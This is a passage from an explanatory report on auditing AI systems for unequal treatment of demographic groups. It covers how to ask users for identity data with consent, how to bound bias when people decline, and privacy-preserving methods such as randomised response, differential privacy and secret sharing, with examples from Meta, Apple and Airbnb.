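The first step is to check whether the law allows the question, because the law can prohibit asking even for a good purpose. An American lender, for example, generally can't ask about race on a car loan application unless it is running a self-test.

### How purpose and trust affect the answers

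The notice can be short: "We want to know whether our advice is equally useful to people from different backgrounds. You don't have to answer, and your answer won't change the advice you get. We will delete your answer by 1 March."

People care a good deal about why their data is collected. The *Demographic Data Study* surveyed 4,046 British adults in the winter of 2022–23 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Participants chose between pairs of invented schemes for collecting personal details to test a system for bias. They were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a scheme if it helped a hospital test a diagnostic tool than if it helped a car insurer check its prices. They were 12 points more likely to choose one that gave the data to a university instead of a large technology company. Letting people control how their own data was used added 8 points, compared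 with leaving this to the organisation running the test.

He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, put similar choices to job seekers in Europe. They analysed answers from 795 respondents, who rated how acceptable they found each feature of an audit, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Audits run by regulators or auditing agencies averaged 74, and those run by the companies that develop hiring systems averaged 64. Sharing data without payment scored 40, and sharing it for a $5 gift card scored 80.

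When asked directly what mattered to them, participants put privacy protection first and payment last. But when they chose between complete schemes, payment influenced their choices most. A company that asks users what would persuade them to answer may therefore be misled. These results also don't predict how many people would answer a real question, especially since the participants were already taking paid surveys.

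Response rates vary widely between real questionnaires. *Adults' willingness to report sexual orientation and gender identity* studied about 41,700 people who registered for a health app in late 2022 and went on to its optional questions. Nearly 19% skipped the question on gender identity, and a similar share skipped the one on sexual orientation. *Participants' reactions to the inclusion of sexual orientation and gender identity measures* found much lower rates among 19,496 participants in the California Teachers Study, a long-running health project. Only 2% declined to give their sexual orientation and 1% declined a gender identity question, while 16% declined to give their income.

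Trust probably explains part of the difference, because the teachers had been answering the project's questions for years. But they also differed from the app's users in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much trust matters. A new chatbot will probably get results closer to the app's, or worse.

### When to ask

Asking at sign-up reaches everyone, but a new user may suspect that the answer affects the service, or may not finish signing up. Contreras reported that the Census Bureau has similarly argued for dropping its race question because it believes a shorter form could encourage more people to respond.

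Asking later makes it easier for people to believe that their answer won't affect the advice. An employer can wait until it has made its hiring decision. The assistant makes no final decision, and if it waits a month, many people who got useless advice will have left. It could ask everyone once, shortly after first advising them, on a separate screen that they can close.

### Writing the categories

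The makers could ask, "Do you belong to group X?" This collects the least information, but it singles out the group and may alarm its members. A longer list of groups draws less attention to any one of them, but it collects details about everyone else that the audit may not need. Either way, the makers should first test the wording with members of the group.

Listing too few options leads to wrong answers as well as offending people. In *Examining the Impact of Question Construction on Reporting of Sexual Identity*, some young adults saw a common short question and others saw a longer list. Of the 642 people who saw the longer list, 12% chose an option that was missing from the short one. Among women, 6.6% identified as gay or lesbian on the short version and 2.1% on the long one, presumably because some women preferred terms such as "queer" or "pansexual".

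People should be able to tick several boxes and write in their own description. But someone has to decide how to group the written answers, and an unusual one may identify the person who wrote it. Developers also have to decide whether to compare everyone who ticked group X or only those who ticked X alone. They should choose the comparison before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one with the smaller gap.

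The revised American federal standard offers a tested model for asking about race. According to NPR, it uses a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and people can choose more than one answer. The older format uses two questions, first whether someone is Hispanic or Latino and then what their race is. Talking Points Memo reported that Hispanic, Latino, Middle Eastern and North African people regularly ticked "some other race" on the older forms, which left researchers unsure who they were.

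The standard is still in force, but its future is uncertain. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that it remained in effect but extended some deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit plans for adopting it. Agencies have until 28 September 2029 to update their existing forms, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. A think tank founded by the budget office's current director opposes the new standard, arguing that finer categories generate more grievances.

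The Census Bureau's main annual survey is keeping the 1997 categories for now, so a company that wants to compare its users with census figures may need to use them. The company can't fully convert answers from the new combined question to the older categories, because someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" has answered the new question completely but has not given a race under the 1997 categories.

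### Asking about gender in two steps

A transgender woman may well answer "woman" to a single question about gender. The answer is correct, but auditors can't use it to find out whether the system works worse for transgender people. With a two-step question, people give the sex recorded at their birth and then their current gender, usually from more than two options. Comparing the answers identifies many transgender people who would not tick a box marked "transgender".

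This reveals something that a person may have told very few others, so a company should use it only if it intends to make that comparison. A low error rate can also distort the results when the group is small. Suppose 500 of 100,000 people are transgender and answer correctly, while 0.5% of the other 99,500 misread one of the questions. Almost 500 people would then be wrongly counted as transgender, about half of everyone in that count.

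Offering only a choice between male and female causes a different problem. *Are You a Boy or a Girl?*, a study of young people who skipped this question, distinguishes those the question doesn't fit from those who fear their details could identify them. The study used a question about age to help tell the two groups apart, because someone worried about being identified has reason to skip that too. A company can make the same check by comparing how often people skip each of its questions.

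### What makes a refusal real

"Prefer not to say" should be as easy to choose as any other answer, with nothing selected in advance. *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity (SOGI)*, a tutorial on collecting such data, recommends turning off any setting that forces people to answer. It also suggests a separate "I don't know" option, which distinguishes people who are unsure from those who decline to answer. In the experiment on sexual identity, 5% of those given the longer list said they were questioning or unsure.

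A person who declines must get the same service as before. The assistant should not hide features, give less detailed advice, make the person wait, or ask again next week. To avoid asking again, developers need to record that the person has seen the question, but not which button they pressed. Leaving out the choice is safer because some groups decline more often than others. In the health app, 11% of Asian users skipped the gender identity question, compared with 18% of Black users.

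The company must also leave the field blank when someone declines to answer. If it runs that person's name through a classifier, "prefer not to say" only changes how the company gets the label. The law sometimes requires American mortgage lenders to guess, but other companies may be tempted to do it by choice. Practitioners interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) complained that self-reported data was often incomplete, and some used the few survey answers they had only to check labels they had inferred from other sources.

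### Keeping the answers separate and letting people change them

The answers should be stored under random codes in a separate file that neither the chatbot nor the staff who run it can open, and kept out of the chatbot's memory and training data. Data Values Digest's *How to build data justice into AI systems* warns of a company that collects applicants' details to test its hiring software and then uses them to target job adverts. The applicants' consent to the test does not cover this second use.

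If the makers want to use the answers to improve the model as well as test it, they should say so in the original notice. This need not put people off. Participants in the study by He and colleagues rated the use of their data for both purposes at 79, compared with 72 for testing alone. The researchers suspect people saw the broader use as a more meaningful contribution to fairness.

People should be able to see, correct and delete their answers in the same place they gave them. This partly conflicts with anonymity, because the company can't delete a person's answer if it no longer knows which one is theirs. One solution is to keep the link between users and codes in a third file until the deletion date. Another is to give each user their code and keep no copy, but then anyone who loses the code can no longer change their answer. Deleting an answer won't change totals the company has already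 published, and the notice should explain this.

### Apple's question about identity cards

Since 2022, iPhone users in some American states have been able to add a driving licence or other state identity card to Apple's Wallet app. The user photographs the card and takes a selfie, and the state approves or rejects the request. A check like this could fail more often for older people or people with darker skin.

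Apple may therefore ask users to share details such as their age range, their sex and the apparent skin tone in their selfie. Users who agree share these details for 90 days and can stop at any time in the phone's settings. The phone adds random noise to the details before sending them, a method called differential privacy. Apple then compares the states' decisions across groups without linking the details to anyone's identity.

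The question appears on a screen at the end of setup, according to Partnership on AI. This makes it clearer that the answer isn't part of the application. But someone who gives up because the camera keeps rejecting their selfie might never reach that screen, and the test would then miss one of the failures that are most important to count.

Apple asks people for permission but doesn't ask them to describe themselves. Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy* explains that age, sex and, where available, race come from the identity card. Skin tone is inferred, with the user's agreement. The sex on a licence may be wrong for a transgender person who has not been able to change it.

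Experts consulted for Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* recommended several practices that Apple follows, including the opt-in, the 90-day limit and a clear list of what the user will share. They also concluded that protecting privacy does not by itself address all the harms of collecting such data. Apple is a partner of the organisation and supplied details of the system, so the assessment is not fully independent. Apple's two notices don't include the proportion of users who agree or any results, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well the method works.

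### When the people who decline are different

Suppose the makers of the job-advice assistant ask all 10,000 users, and 6,000 answer.

| | Users | Useless answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, group X | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Answered, everyone else | 5,400 | 1,080 | 20% |
| Declined | 4,000 | 940 | 23.5% |
| All users | 10,000 | 2,200 | 22% |

Among people who responded, the gap between group X and everyone else is 10 percentage points, but the true gap is 20. Of the 400 members of group X who declined, 220 had received useless answers. Perhaps people who had received bad advice were less willing to help the company.

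Within group X, the people who answered had been better served than those who declined. Checking whether the sample is representative would not reveal this difference, because the response rate was 60% both in group X and among everyone else.

The makers can still work out how wrong the result might be. Suppose they know from an outside source that about 1,000 of their users belong to group X, so that 400 of the decliners must be members. If *f* is the failure rate among members who answered and *d* is the share of the group that declined, the true rate for the group lies between

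*f × (1 − d)* and *f × (1 − d) + d*

Here *f* is 30% and *d* is 40%, so group X's failure rate is between 18% and 58%. At 18%, none of the 400 decliners in group X got a useless answer, so all 940 failures among decliners belong to everyone else. Everyone else's rate is then 22.4%, and the gap is −4 points. At 58%, all 400 got useless answers, everyone else's rate is 18%, and the gap is +40 points. If the makers didn't know how many decliners belonged to group X, the gap could be anywhere from −27 to +60 points.

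These ranges are too wide to be of much use, but the overall failure rates can be compared without labels. The assistant failed 23.5% of decliners and 21% of the people who answered. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The makers should therefore not assume that the 10-point gap holds for decliners. The difference in overall rates doesn't show which group is affected, and equal rates would not have ruled out a problem. If the assistant had failed only 17% of the decliners outside group X, the overall rates would have matched and hidden the problem.

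Survey researchers usually deal with low response rates by sending reminders, but here that would mean pressing people who have already refused. The makers would do better to start with a smaller random sample and give people a better reason to answer. They could pay 1,000 users $5 each, which is about the cost of a modest survey. If 90% of the group's members in the sample answered, the range caused by refusals would be 10 points wide instead of 40. The smaller sample would add a margin of error, but the makers could calculate it without knowing why people refused.

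### Objections to asking

Asking people for demographic data can alarm them more than inferring it without their knowledge. One expert quoted in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* wondered whether a platform with no gender data was supposed to show all its users a pop-up asking about their gender identity. Users might reasonably wonder why the company wanted to know.

The British survey suggests that people would rather be asked for their characteristics than have them predicted. 65% said they would be comfortable giving their details to an outside organisation for fairness checks, and 10% said they would be uncomfortable. For an organisation predicting their characteristics from data it already held, 36% were comfortable and 23% uncomfortable. The two questions also differed in that only the first involved an outside organisation. People rarely learn that a company has guessed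 their characteristics, so a company that guesses will get fewer complaints than one that asks, even if its users would object more strongly. In the California study, where people could comment on the new questions, 151 of the 19,496 participants (less than 1%) reacted negatively.

Better wording won't help people who have good reason to fear the record itself, such as an immigrant who expects the government to demand it. If many members of group X share this fear, the makers should look for a test that needs no labels.

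A more serious objection is that people can't freely consent to a request from an institution that has power over them. He and colleagues note that valid consent may be impossible in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job may be afraid to refuse. In the British survey, 77% said they would not be concerned about giving such details in a job application, but someone who is unconcerned can still feel unable to say no. Payment has the same drawback, since $5 is harder for someone out of work to refuse.

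Employers can reduce the pressure to answer by asking after the decision and having an independent body collect the answers, so the employer never learns who declined. The job-advice assistant has less power than an employer, but some of its users are desperate for work and may not believe refusing is safe. If its developers can't make refusal safe, they should not rely on consent, and in Europe they would need another legal basis.

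People may describe themselves differently from how others see and treat them. Under the first American federal standard, issued in 1977, officials were to classify people of mixed background by the category that best matched their "recognition in [their] community" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This gave people less say over their own label but was arguably more useful for studying discrimination. Some American health surveys now ask people how others usually classify them, which measures perception while still letting people answer for themselves.

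Even asking users whether they belong to group X would not fully solve the problem for a chatbot, which never sees them. Someone outside the group may write the way many of its members do and get the same poor advice. A survey would count that person as outside the group, even if they answered honestly, so the makers would also need paired prompts to find out whether the chatbot was reacting to the way people write.

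## Testing for unequal treatment without keeping identity records

If many members of group X are afraid to identify themselves, the developers of the job-advice assistant could decide not to keep group labels. The strongest objection is that the assistant would keep giving useless answers to 40% of the group without anyone knowing. A system without a race field can still discriminate through proxies, and developers are unlikely to fix a gap they have never measured.

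### What goes unseen without group data

A system can discriminate even if it never works out anyone's social category. Partnership on AI cites a British algorithm that judged applicants to higher education partly by the quality of their secondary school, which disadvantaged students from poorer schools.

Companies without group data often discover discrimination only when users complain in public. Google Photos tagged pictures of Black users as gorillas, and the Apple Card reportedly gave women lower credit limits. Both problems became known through social media posts. An offensive tag is easy to notice, but someone who gets vague job advice can't tell that others are getting better advice.

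For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about their work on fairness. Almost all called the lack of demographic data a significant barrier. Their companies usually had data on users' gender and age, but few outside employment, health care and finance had data on race. Most therefore did not test for racial bias, though one interviewee said people asked about race at every assessment.

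Privacy law was only part of the reason, as some interviewees said their companies also feared that evidence of a gap would expose them to lawsuits if they had no plan to close it. A company that says it protects privacy by not collecting race may also be protecting itself from lawsuits. The interviews date from about 2020, and the researchers found many participants through their own contacts, so we can't infer from the interviews how common this fear is today.

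One health-care interviewee described a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. The team traced some of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection. It would probably have missed this if it had deleted the language field to make the model neutral.

The objection shows that someone has to compare groups, but not that a company needs a label for every user. Partnership on AI itself points out that small studies and interviews can also reveal disparities, and that making a group visible has sometimes led to more surveillance of it. Bogen (2024) argues in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, that testing is possible without demographic data and that lacking the data doesn't justify collecting it carelessly. The methods below start with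 those that need no identity data about users.

### Inventing users

The paired prompts described earlier need no data about real people, so a company can run them before release. For example, an employer could test a CV scanner with fictional names before using it on applicants.

A company can also generate a population of artificial users, but He and colleagues warn that such data may differ from real data and tends to inherit its biases. The company also can't use artificial users, or the invented conversations discussed under Article 4a, to measure how often real members of group X get a useless answer.

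A reviewer can even start with no data. One interviewee in the study by Andrus and colleagues worked with a client's staff to map how discrimination could arise in their system. Reviewers can use such a map to decide what to test, but it can't show how often discrimination occurs.

### Finding the users a system serves badly

A company can also search for clusters of users who get poor results, without naming any social category. Bogen calls this cohort discovery. The makers of the job-advice assistant could sort conversations by the kind of work people want:

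| Work wanted | Users | Useless answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and sales | 6,000 | 1,080 | 18% |
| Health and care | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
| Market trading | 1,000 | 520 | 52% |

The assistant clearly has too little information about market trading, and its developers can correct this without finding out how many traders belong to group X.

This works only if the failures are concentrated somewhere the makers look. If group X gets slightly worse advice in every trade, no row of the table will stand out. Searching many clusters also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a search of 100 clusters would flag about five even if the assistant served them all equally well, so the makers should check each finding on new conversations.

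Users' complaints can help narrow the search. Some practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed used written feedback to choose which groups to examine, because five characteristics with four options each already give 1,024 combinations. But people who have given up on a service may not send feedback. The makers should also avoid recording which cluster each user belongs to, since a cluster such as "market traders who write in dialect" could stand in for a group label.

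### Training for the worst-served users

A developer can train a model to make fewer large errors without first finding out which group it serves badly. Ordinary training reduces the average error, and a small group has little effect on that average, so the model can still make large errors for its members. If they stop using the service, the next model has even less of their data to learn from and may serve them worse.

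Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed training that ignores small errors and gives extra weight to large ones. The model minimises the average of

*(max(error − η, 0))²*

where *η* is a threshold. If *η* is 2, errors of 1, 3 and 5 contribute 0, 1 and 9. The worst-served person therefore counts nine times as much as the one in the middle, whatever group either belongs to.

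This training method guarantees an upper limit on the average error in each group, provided every group makes up at least a certain share of users. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) points out that the developer has to assume that minimum share in advance. A smaller share can make the limit looser.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They paid online workers to retype tweets in either African American English or Standard American English, then used 1,000 responses to simulate how users would join and leave. For African American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. For Standard American English, satisfaction fell only slightly.

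The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and the models were far simpler than today's chatbots. The researchers also had to sort the tweets by dialect to check whether the method worked. They considered the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people for whom a model makes the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

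Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that such training can concentrate on misclassified cases and outliers. The assistant's training might, for example, focus on nonsense messages that nobody could answer well. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) has a model learn its own groups and proves a limit on how much worse the results can be than those from training with real group labels. But the limit depends on how closely the learned groups match the real ones, which a developer can't check without labels.

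Partial demographic labels may be enough to choose a method for making a model fairer. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some or all of the race and sex labels in American census survey data. This changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels and only a new random seed and sample changed it in 53.8%. When all the labels were hidden, the methods that depended on them had no effect. Tomar always used the full labels to judge the results, so the study doesn't show that an audit can do without them.

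Tomar also found that one method for equalising error rates between groups cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. The makers of the assistant could likewise close their gap by giving useless answers to 40% of users in every group, so they should check each group's failure rate as well as the gap.

### Comparing areas

A company that knows roughly where its users live can compare its results with public figures on who lives there. Suppose the assistant fails 26% of users in a district where 30% of them belong to group X, and 21% in a district where 5% do. The failure rate rises by 5 points as the group's share rises by 25, which suggests a gap of

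*5 ÷ 25 = 20 points*

between group X and everyone else. This is the right answer in the invented example, but only because each group's failure rate is the same in both districts. If the first district simply had fewer jobs, good advice might be harder to give there, and the same figures could arise with no gap between groups.

The comparison also assumes that the assistant's users resemble their neighbours, and it can miss unequal treatment of people on the same street. A large difference between areas is therefore little more than a reason to investigate further. The practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed used such proxies in this way, treating them as weak signals.

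### Recruiting a separate test panel

The assistant's makers could instead recruit paid testers who are willing to state their social category. The makers would then hold this data for the testers but not for ordinary users. Some companies in the interview study obtained data on race this way, with informed consent and a strict legal review.

A panel can include as many members of a small group as the company can recruit. With 500 people from group X and 500 others, the margin of error on a 20-point gap would be about 5.5 points, compared with about 10 for a random sample of 1,000 users.

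The main weakness is that panel members may not behave like users. Someone paid to test job advice may ask simpler questions than someone who has been out of work for a year. The makers can reduce this by recruiting people who are looking for work and asking them to bring their own questions.

### Letting a coin hide each answer

Randomised response lets a company ask its real users whether they belong to group X without learning any one person's true answer. Survey researchers have used it since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each user tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

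If all 10,000 users take part, about 5,000 will answer truthfully, and 500 of those will say yes. The other 5,000 will answer at random, and 2,500 of those will say yes. The company therefore gets 3,000 yeses, or 30%, and can remove the effect of the coins:

*estimated share in group X = 2 × share saying yes − 0.5*

This gives 2 × 0.30 − 0.5 = 10%, give or take 1.8 percentage points because of chance.

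To measure unequal treatment, the makers do the same calculation separately for users who got useless answers and users who got useful ones:

| | Users | Expected yeses | Estimated members of group X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless answers | 2,200 | 750 | 2 × 750 − 1,100 = 400 |
| Useful answers | 7,800 | 2,250 | 2 × 2,250 − 3,900 = 600 |
| All users | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

They estimate that 400 of 1,000 members of group X got useless answers, which matches the true rate of 40%. The remaining 1,800 failures give a rate of 20% for everyone else. The margin of error on the gap is about 9 points, roughly what 1,000 truthful answers would provide. Because each answer is hidden, the company has to ask about ten times as many people to get the same precision.

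A yes still reveals something. Three-quarters of group X will say yes (750 people), as will a quarter of everyone else (2,250). A user who says yes therefore has a 25% chance of belonging to the group, up from 10% before they answered. A no lowers the chance to about 3.6%. European courts have not settled whether a 25% chance is enough to make an answer special category data, so the makers should not assume that the coin flips exempt the answers from the law.

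The method also depends on people following the instructions. If 5% of users distrust the company and say no regardless of the coin tosses, the share of yes answers falls to 28.5% and the estimate to 7%. Software on the user's own device could toss the coins, but then users would have to trust the software.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to state how much an answer or a published figure can reveal about one person. In the coin example, a member of group X says yes with a probability of 75% and anyone else with a probability of 25%, so a yes is three times as likely from a member. A no is three times as likely from a non-member. The definition limits this ratio:

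*P(answer | member) ≤ e^ε × P(answer | non-member)*

The same must hold with the two groups swapped, and for every possible answer. Here the largest ratio is 3, so ε (epsilon) is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

A smaller ε means more privacy and less precision. If users answered truthfully only one time in five, a yes would be 1.5 times as likely from a member as from a non-member, and ε would fall to about 0.4. But the margin of error on the group's share would grow from 1.8 percentage points to 4.8.

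Repeating the question weakens the protection. If someone tosses new coins each year, a second yes raises the chance that they belong to group X from 25% to 50%, and a third raises it to 75%. The company should therefore ask once and reuse the answer.

### Splitting the answers between organisations

A company can get more precise results if an independent organisation holds people's true group labels. The company sends it the outcomes, and the organisation returns only the failure rate for each group. But a thief or a court could then seek the labels from that organisation, and it is unclear whether Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows an outside body to see them at all. Andrus and colleagues add that the outside body would also face hard questions, such as which groups to compare, and might leave them unanswered.

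*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a version for hiring in which a third party asks applicants for their details. The third party creates dummy entries for those who don't answer and later leaves these entries out of the calculation. The employer can't tell who answered, so applicants have less reason to fear that refusing will count against them.

The third party can then split each answer into two numbers that mean nothing separately. In a simple method from He and colleagues, the third party records 1 for a member of group X and 0 for anyone else, chooses a secret random number *r*, and gives one organisation the answer plus *r* and the other the answer minus *r*.

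| User | True answer | *r* | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 |
| B | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | | 32 | −28 |

Each organisation adds up its own column and reveals only the total. The two totals, 32 and −28, average 2, which is the number of members, and neither organisation learns who they are. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that nobody can infer anything about the answer from a share.

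Cryptographers call this kind of shared calculation secure multi-party computation. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used it to measure pay gaps by gender and race without any employer revealing its pay data. The job seekers in the survey by He and colleagues preferred splitting the data between organisations to only anonymising it.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) presents a system that combines one party's estimated probabilities of members' race with another party's test results. The first party can multiply the encrypted results by these probabilities without decrypting them, and neither party can link a row of the combined table to a particular member. Encryption does not correct errors in the estimates, so biased probabilities will produce biased totals.

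### How two totals can expose one person

Even if nobody can read the individual answers, the totals may reveal information about one person. Suppose a report on Monday says 12 members of group X in a small town got useless answers. Sam deletes their account that night, nothing else changes, and Tuesday's report says 11. Anyone who knows Sam left can work out that Sam belongs to group X and got a useless answer.

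Refusing to publish counts below ten would not have helped, because both counts are above ten. Counts of 1,012 and 1,011 would reveal just as much.

Adding a small random number to each count solves this. If the published count is 11 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, nobody can be sure whether the difference comes from Sam or from the random numbers. With ε at ln 3, as in the coin example, any published count is at most three times as likely with Sam in the data as without. Each further count that includes Sam can triple this ratio again, so the organisation has to limit how many it publishes.

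This noise changes a count by only about one person on average, because a trusted organisation adds it once, to the total. In randomised response, every user adds noise to their own answer, so the estimate of 400 could easily be wrong by 80. Results from small samples can still be unreliable. He and colleagues cite a study which found that fairness measures remained reliable with 1,000 people when ε was about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 when ε was about 0.05.

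### Meta's encrypted survey

Meta combined secret shares and noise in a survey of Instagram users in the United States. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) describes the approaches the company was considering. Meta (2021) named the polling company YouGov as the survey's administrator, and three universities and the technology company Oasis Labs as holders of the data.

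Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains the steps:

1. A notice on Instagram invites the user to state their race or ethnicity on the survey company's site.
2. The survey company stores the answer under a random code. Meta knows which user has which code but can't see the answer.
3. The survey company splits the answer into shares, sends them to the outside organisations and deletes the original within 30 days.
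4. Meta sends those organisations an encrypted result for each code, such as a score from one of its models.
5. The organisations calculate a total for each racial group, add noise and return it to Meta.

Nobody can recover an answer without every share, so a thief would have to break into every organisation that holds one. But the survey still misses people who ignore the notice. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics*, which discusses a related technique, asks who remains "not seen" in the data, a question that applies equally to a voluntary survey.

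Meta appears not to have published any results. Meta's *Responsible AI* lists the survey among its 2022 advances, but The Decoder later reported that the company had disbanded its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI. Roy Austin, who led Meta's civil rights team and signed the 2022 announcement, left in January 2025, according to Axios (2025). The project is good evidence that a large company can build such a system, but there is no public evidence that it reduced a disparity.

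Meta used inferred race when it had to satisfy a court. Under a settlement with the Justice Department, it built software to make the audience that sees a housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it. Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* reported that the court's supervision would last until June 2026. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, describes compliance figures that rely on BISG with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise to protect the people in those figures, but it doesn't correct BISG's errors.

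### Airbnb's measurement of perceived race

Airbnb has published results from Project Lighthouse, the study of perceived race that it launched in the United States in 2020. It judged perceived race from first names and profile photos, and its 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests, according to Fortune (2022). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the share of requests that ended in a booking:

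| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The gap nearly halved, as Airbnb emphasises, but much of the narrowing came from failures becoming rarer for everyone. In 2021, 8.6% of requests from guests perceived as Black failed, compared with 5.9% for guests perceived as white. In 2023 the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%. Requests from guests perceived as Black were therefore 46% more likely to fail in 2021 and still 37% more likely in 2023.

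Airbnb let more guests book without a host's approval and made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Neither change required knowing anyone's race, and both could help all guests. But Airbnb made many other changes over the same period and reports no comparison group, so its figures can't show how much these two contributed.

Airbnb says it doesn't attach perceived race to particular people or accounts. This avoids keeping identity records but still involves inference, because Airbnb has to guess the race of the guests in its sample. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) describes the project as still in use, though the company's latest published figures are for 2023.

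### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the company wants to know.

| What the company wants to know | Method | Identity data about its users |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system react to signs of a person's identity? | Paired prompts | None |
| Which users get the worst results? | Cluster search | None |
| Are results worse where more of the group lives? | Area comparison | Approximate location |
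| Roughly how often does the system fail the group? | Test panel | None, because the panel is separate |
| How often does it fail the group's real users? | Randomised response | One disguised answer from each user |
| How often, with more precision? | Third party or secret shares, with noise | True answers that the company can't read |
| Do other people treat users differently by appearance? | Perceived race in a sample | A guess about each person in the sample |

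The table leaves out training for the worst-served users because it is a way to improve a model, not to test it.

The makers of the job-advice assistant should start with paired prompts and a cluster search, which cost little and help identify causes the makers can fix. Neither method can rule out a gap, so the makers should then recruit a panel of about 1,000 people. If the panel shows a gap and they want to confirm it among real users, a small company can afford randomised response, but probably not splitting answers between universities.

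### When stated labels are still necessary

These methods work badly for very small groups. If only 50 of the 10,000 users belonged to a group, randomised response would estimate its size with a margin of error of about 170 people. The same problem affects combinations such as older women in group X. To measure unequal treatment of these groups, the company would need truthful answers, probably from a panel that deliberately recruits their members.

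A company also needs some stated labels to check its other methods. Without them, it can't know whether a cluster corresponds to a social category, or whether a probe or an area comparison measures what it should. A small sample with a fixed deletion date is usually enough.

Some laws require identity records. American mortgage lenders must ask applicants their race, and New York City doesn't accept inferred labels in audits of hiring tools.

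Totals also give little help in compensating particular people, such as the kidney patients who had lost waiting time. But if the job-advice assistant's only fault was giving some users useless answers, its makers could offer better advice to all 2,200 of them, including the 400 in group X, without asking who belonged to the group.
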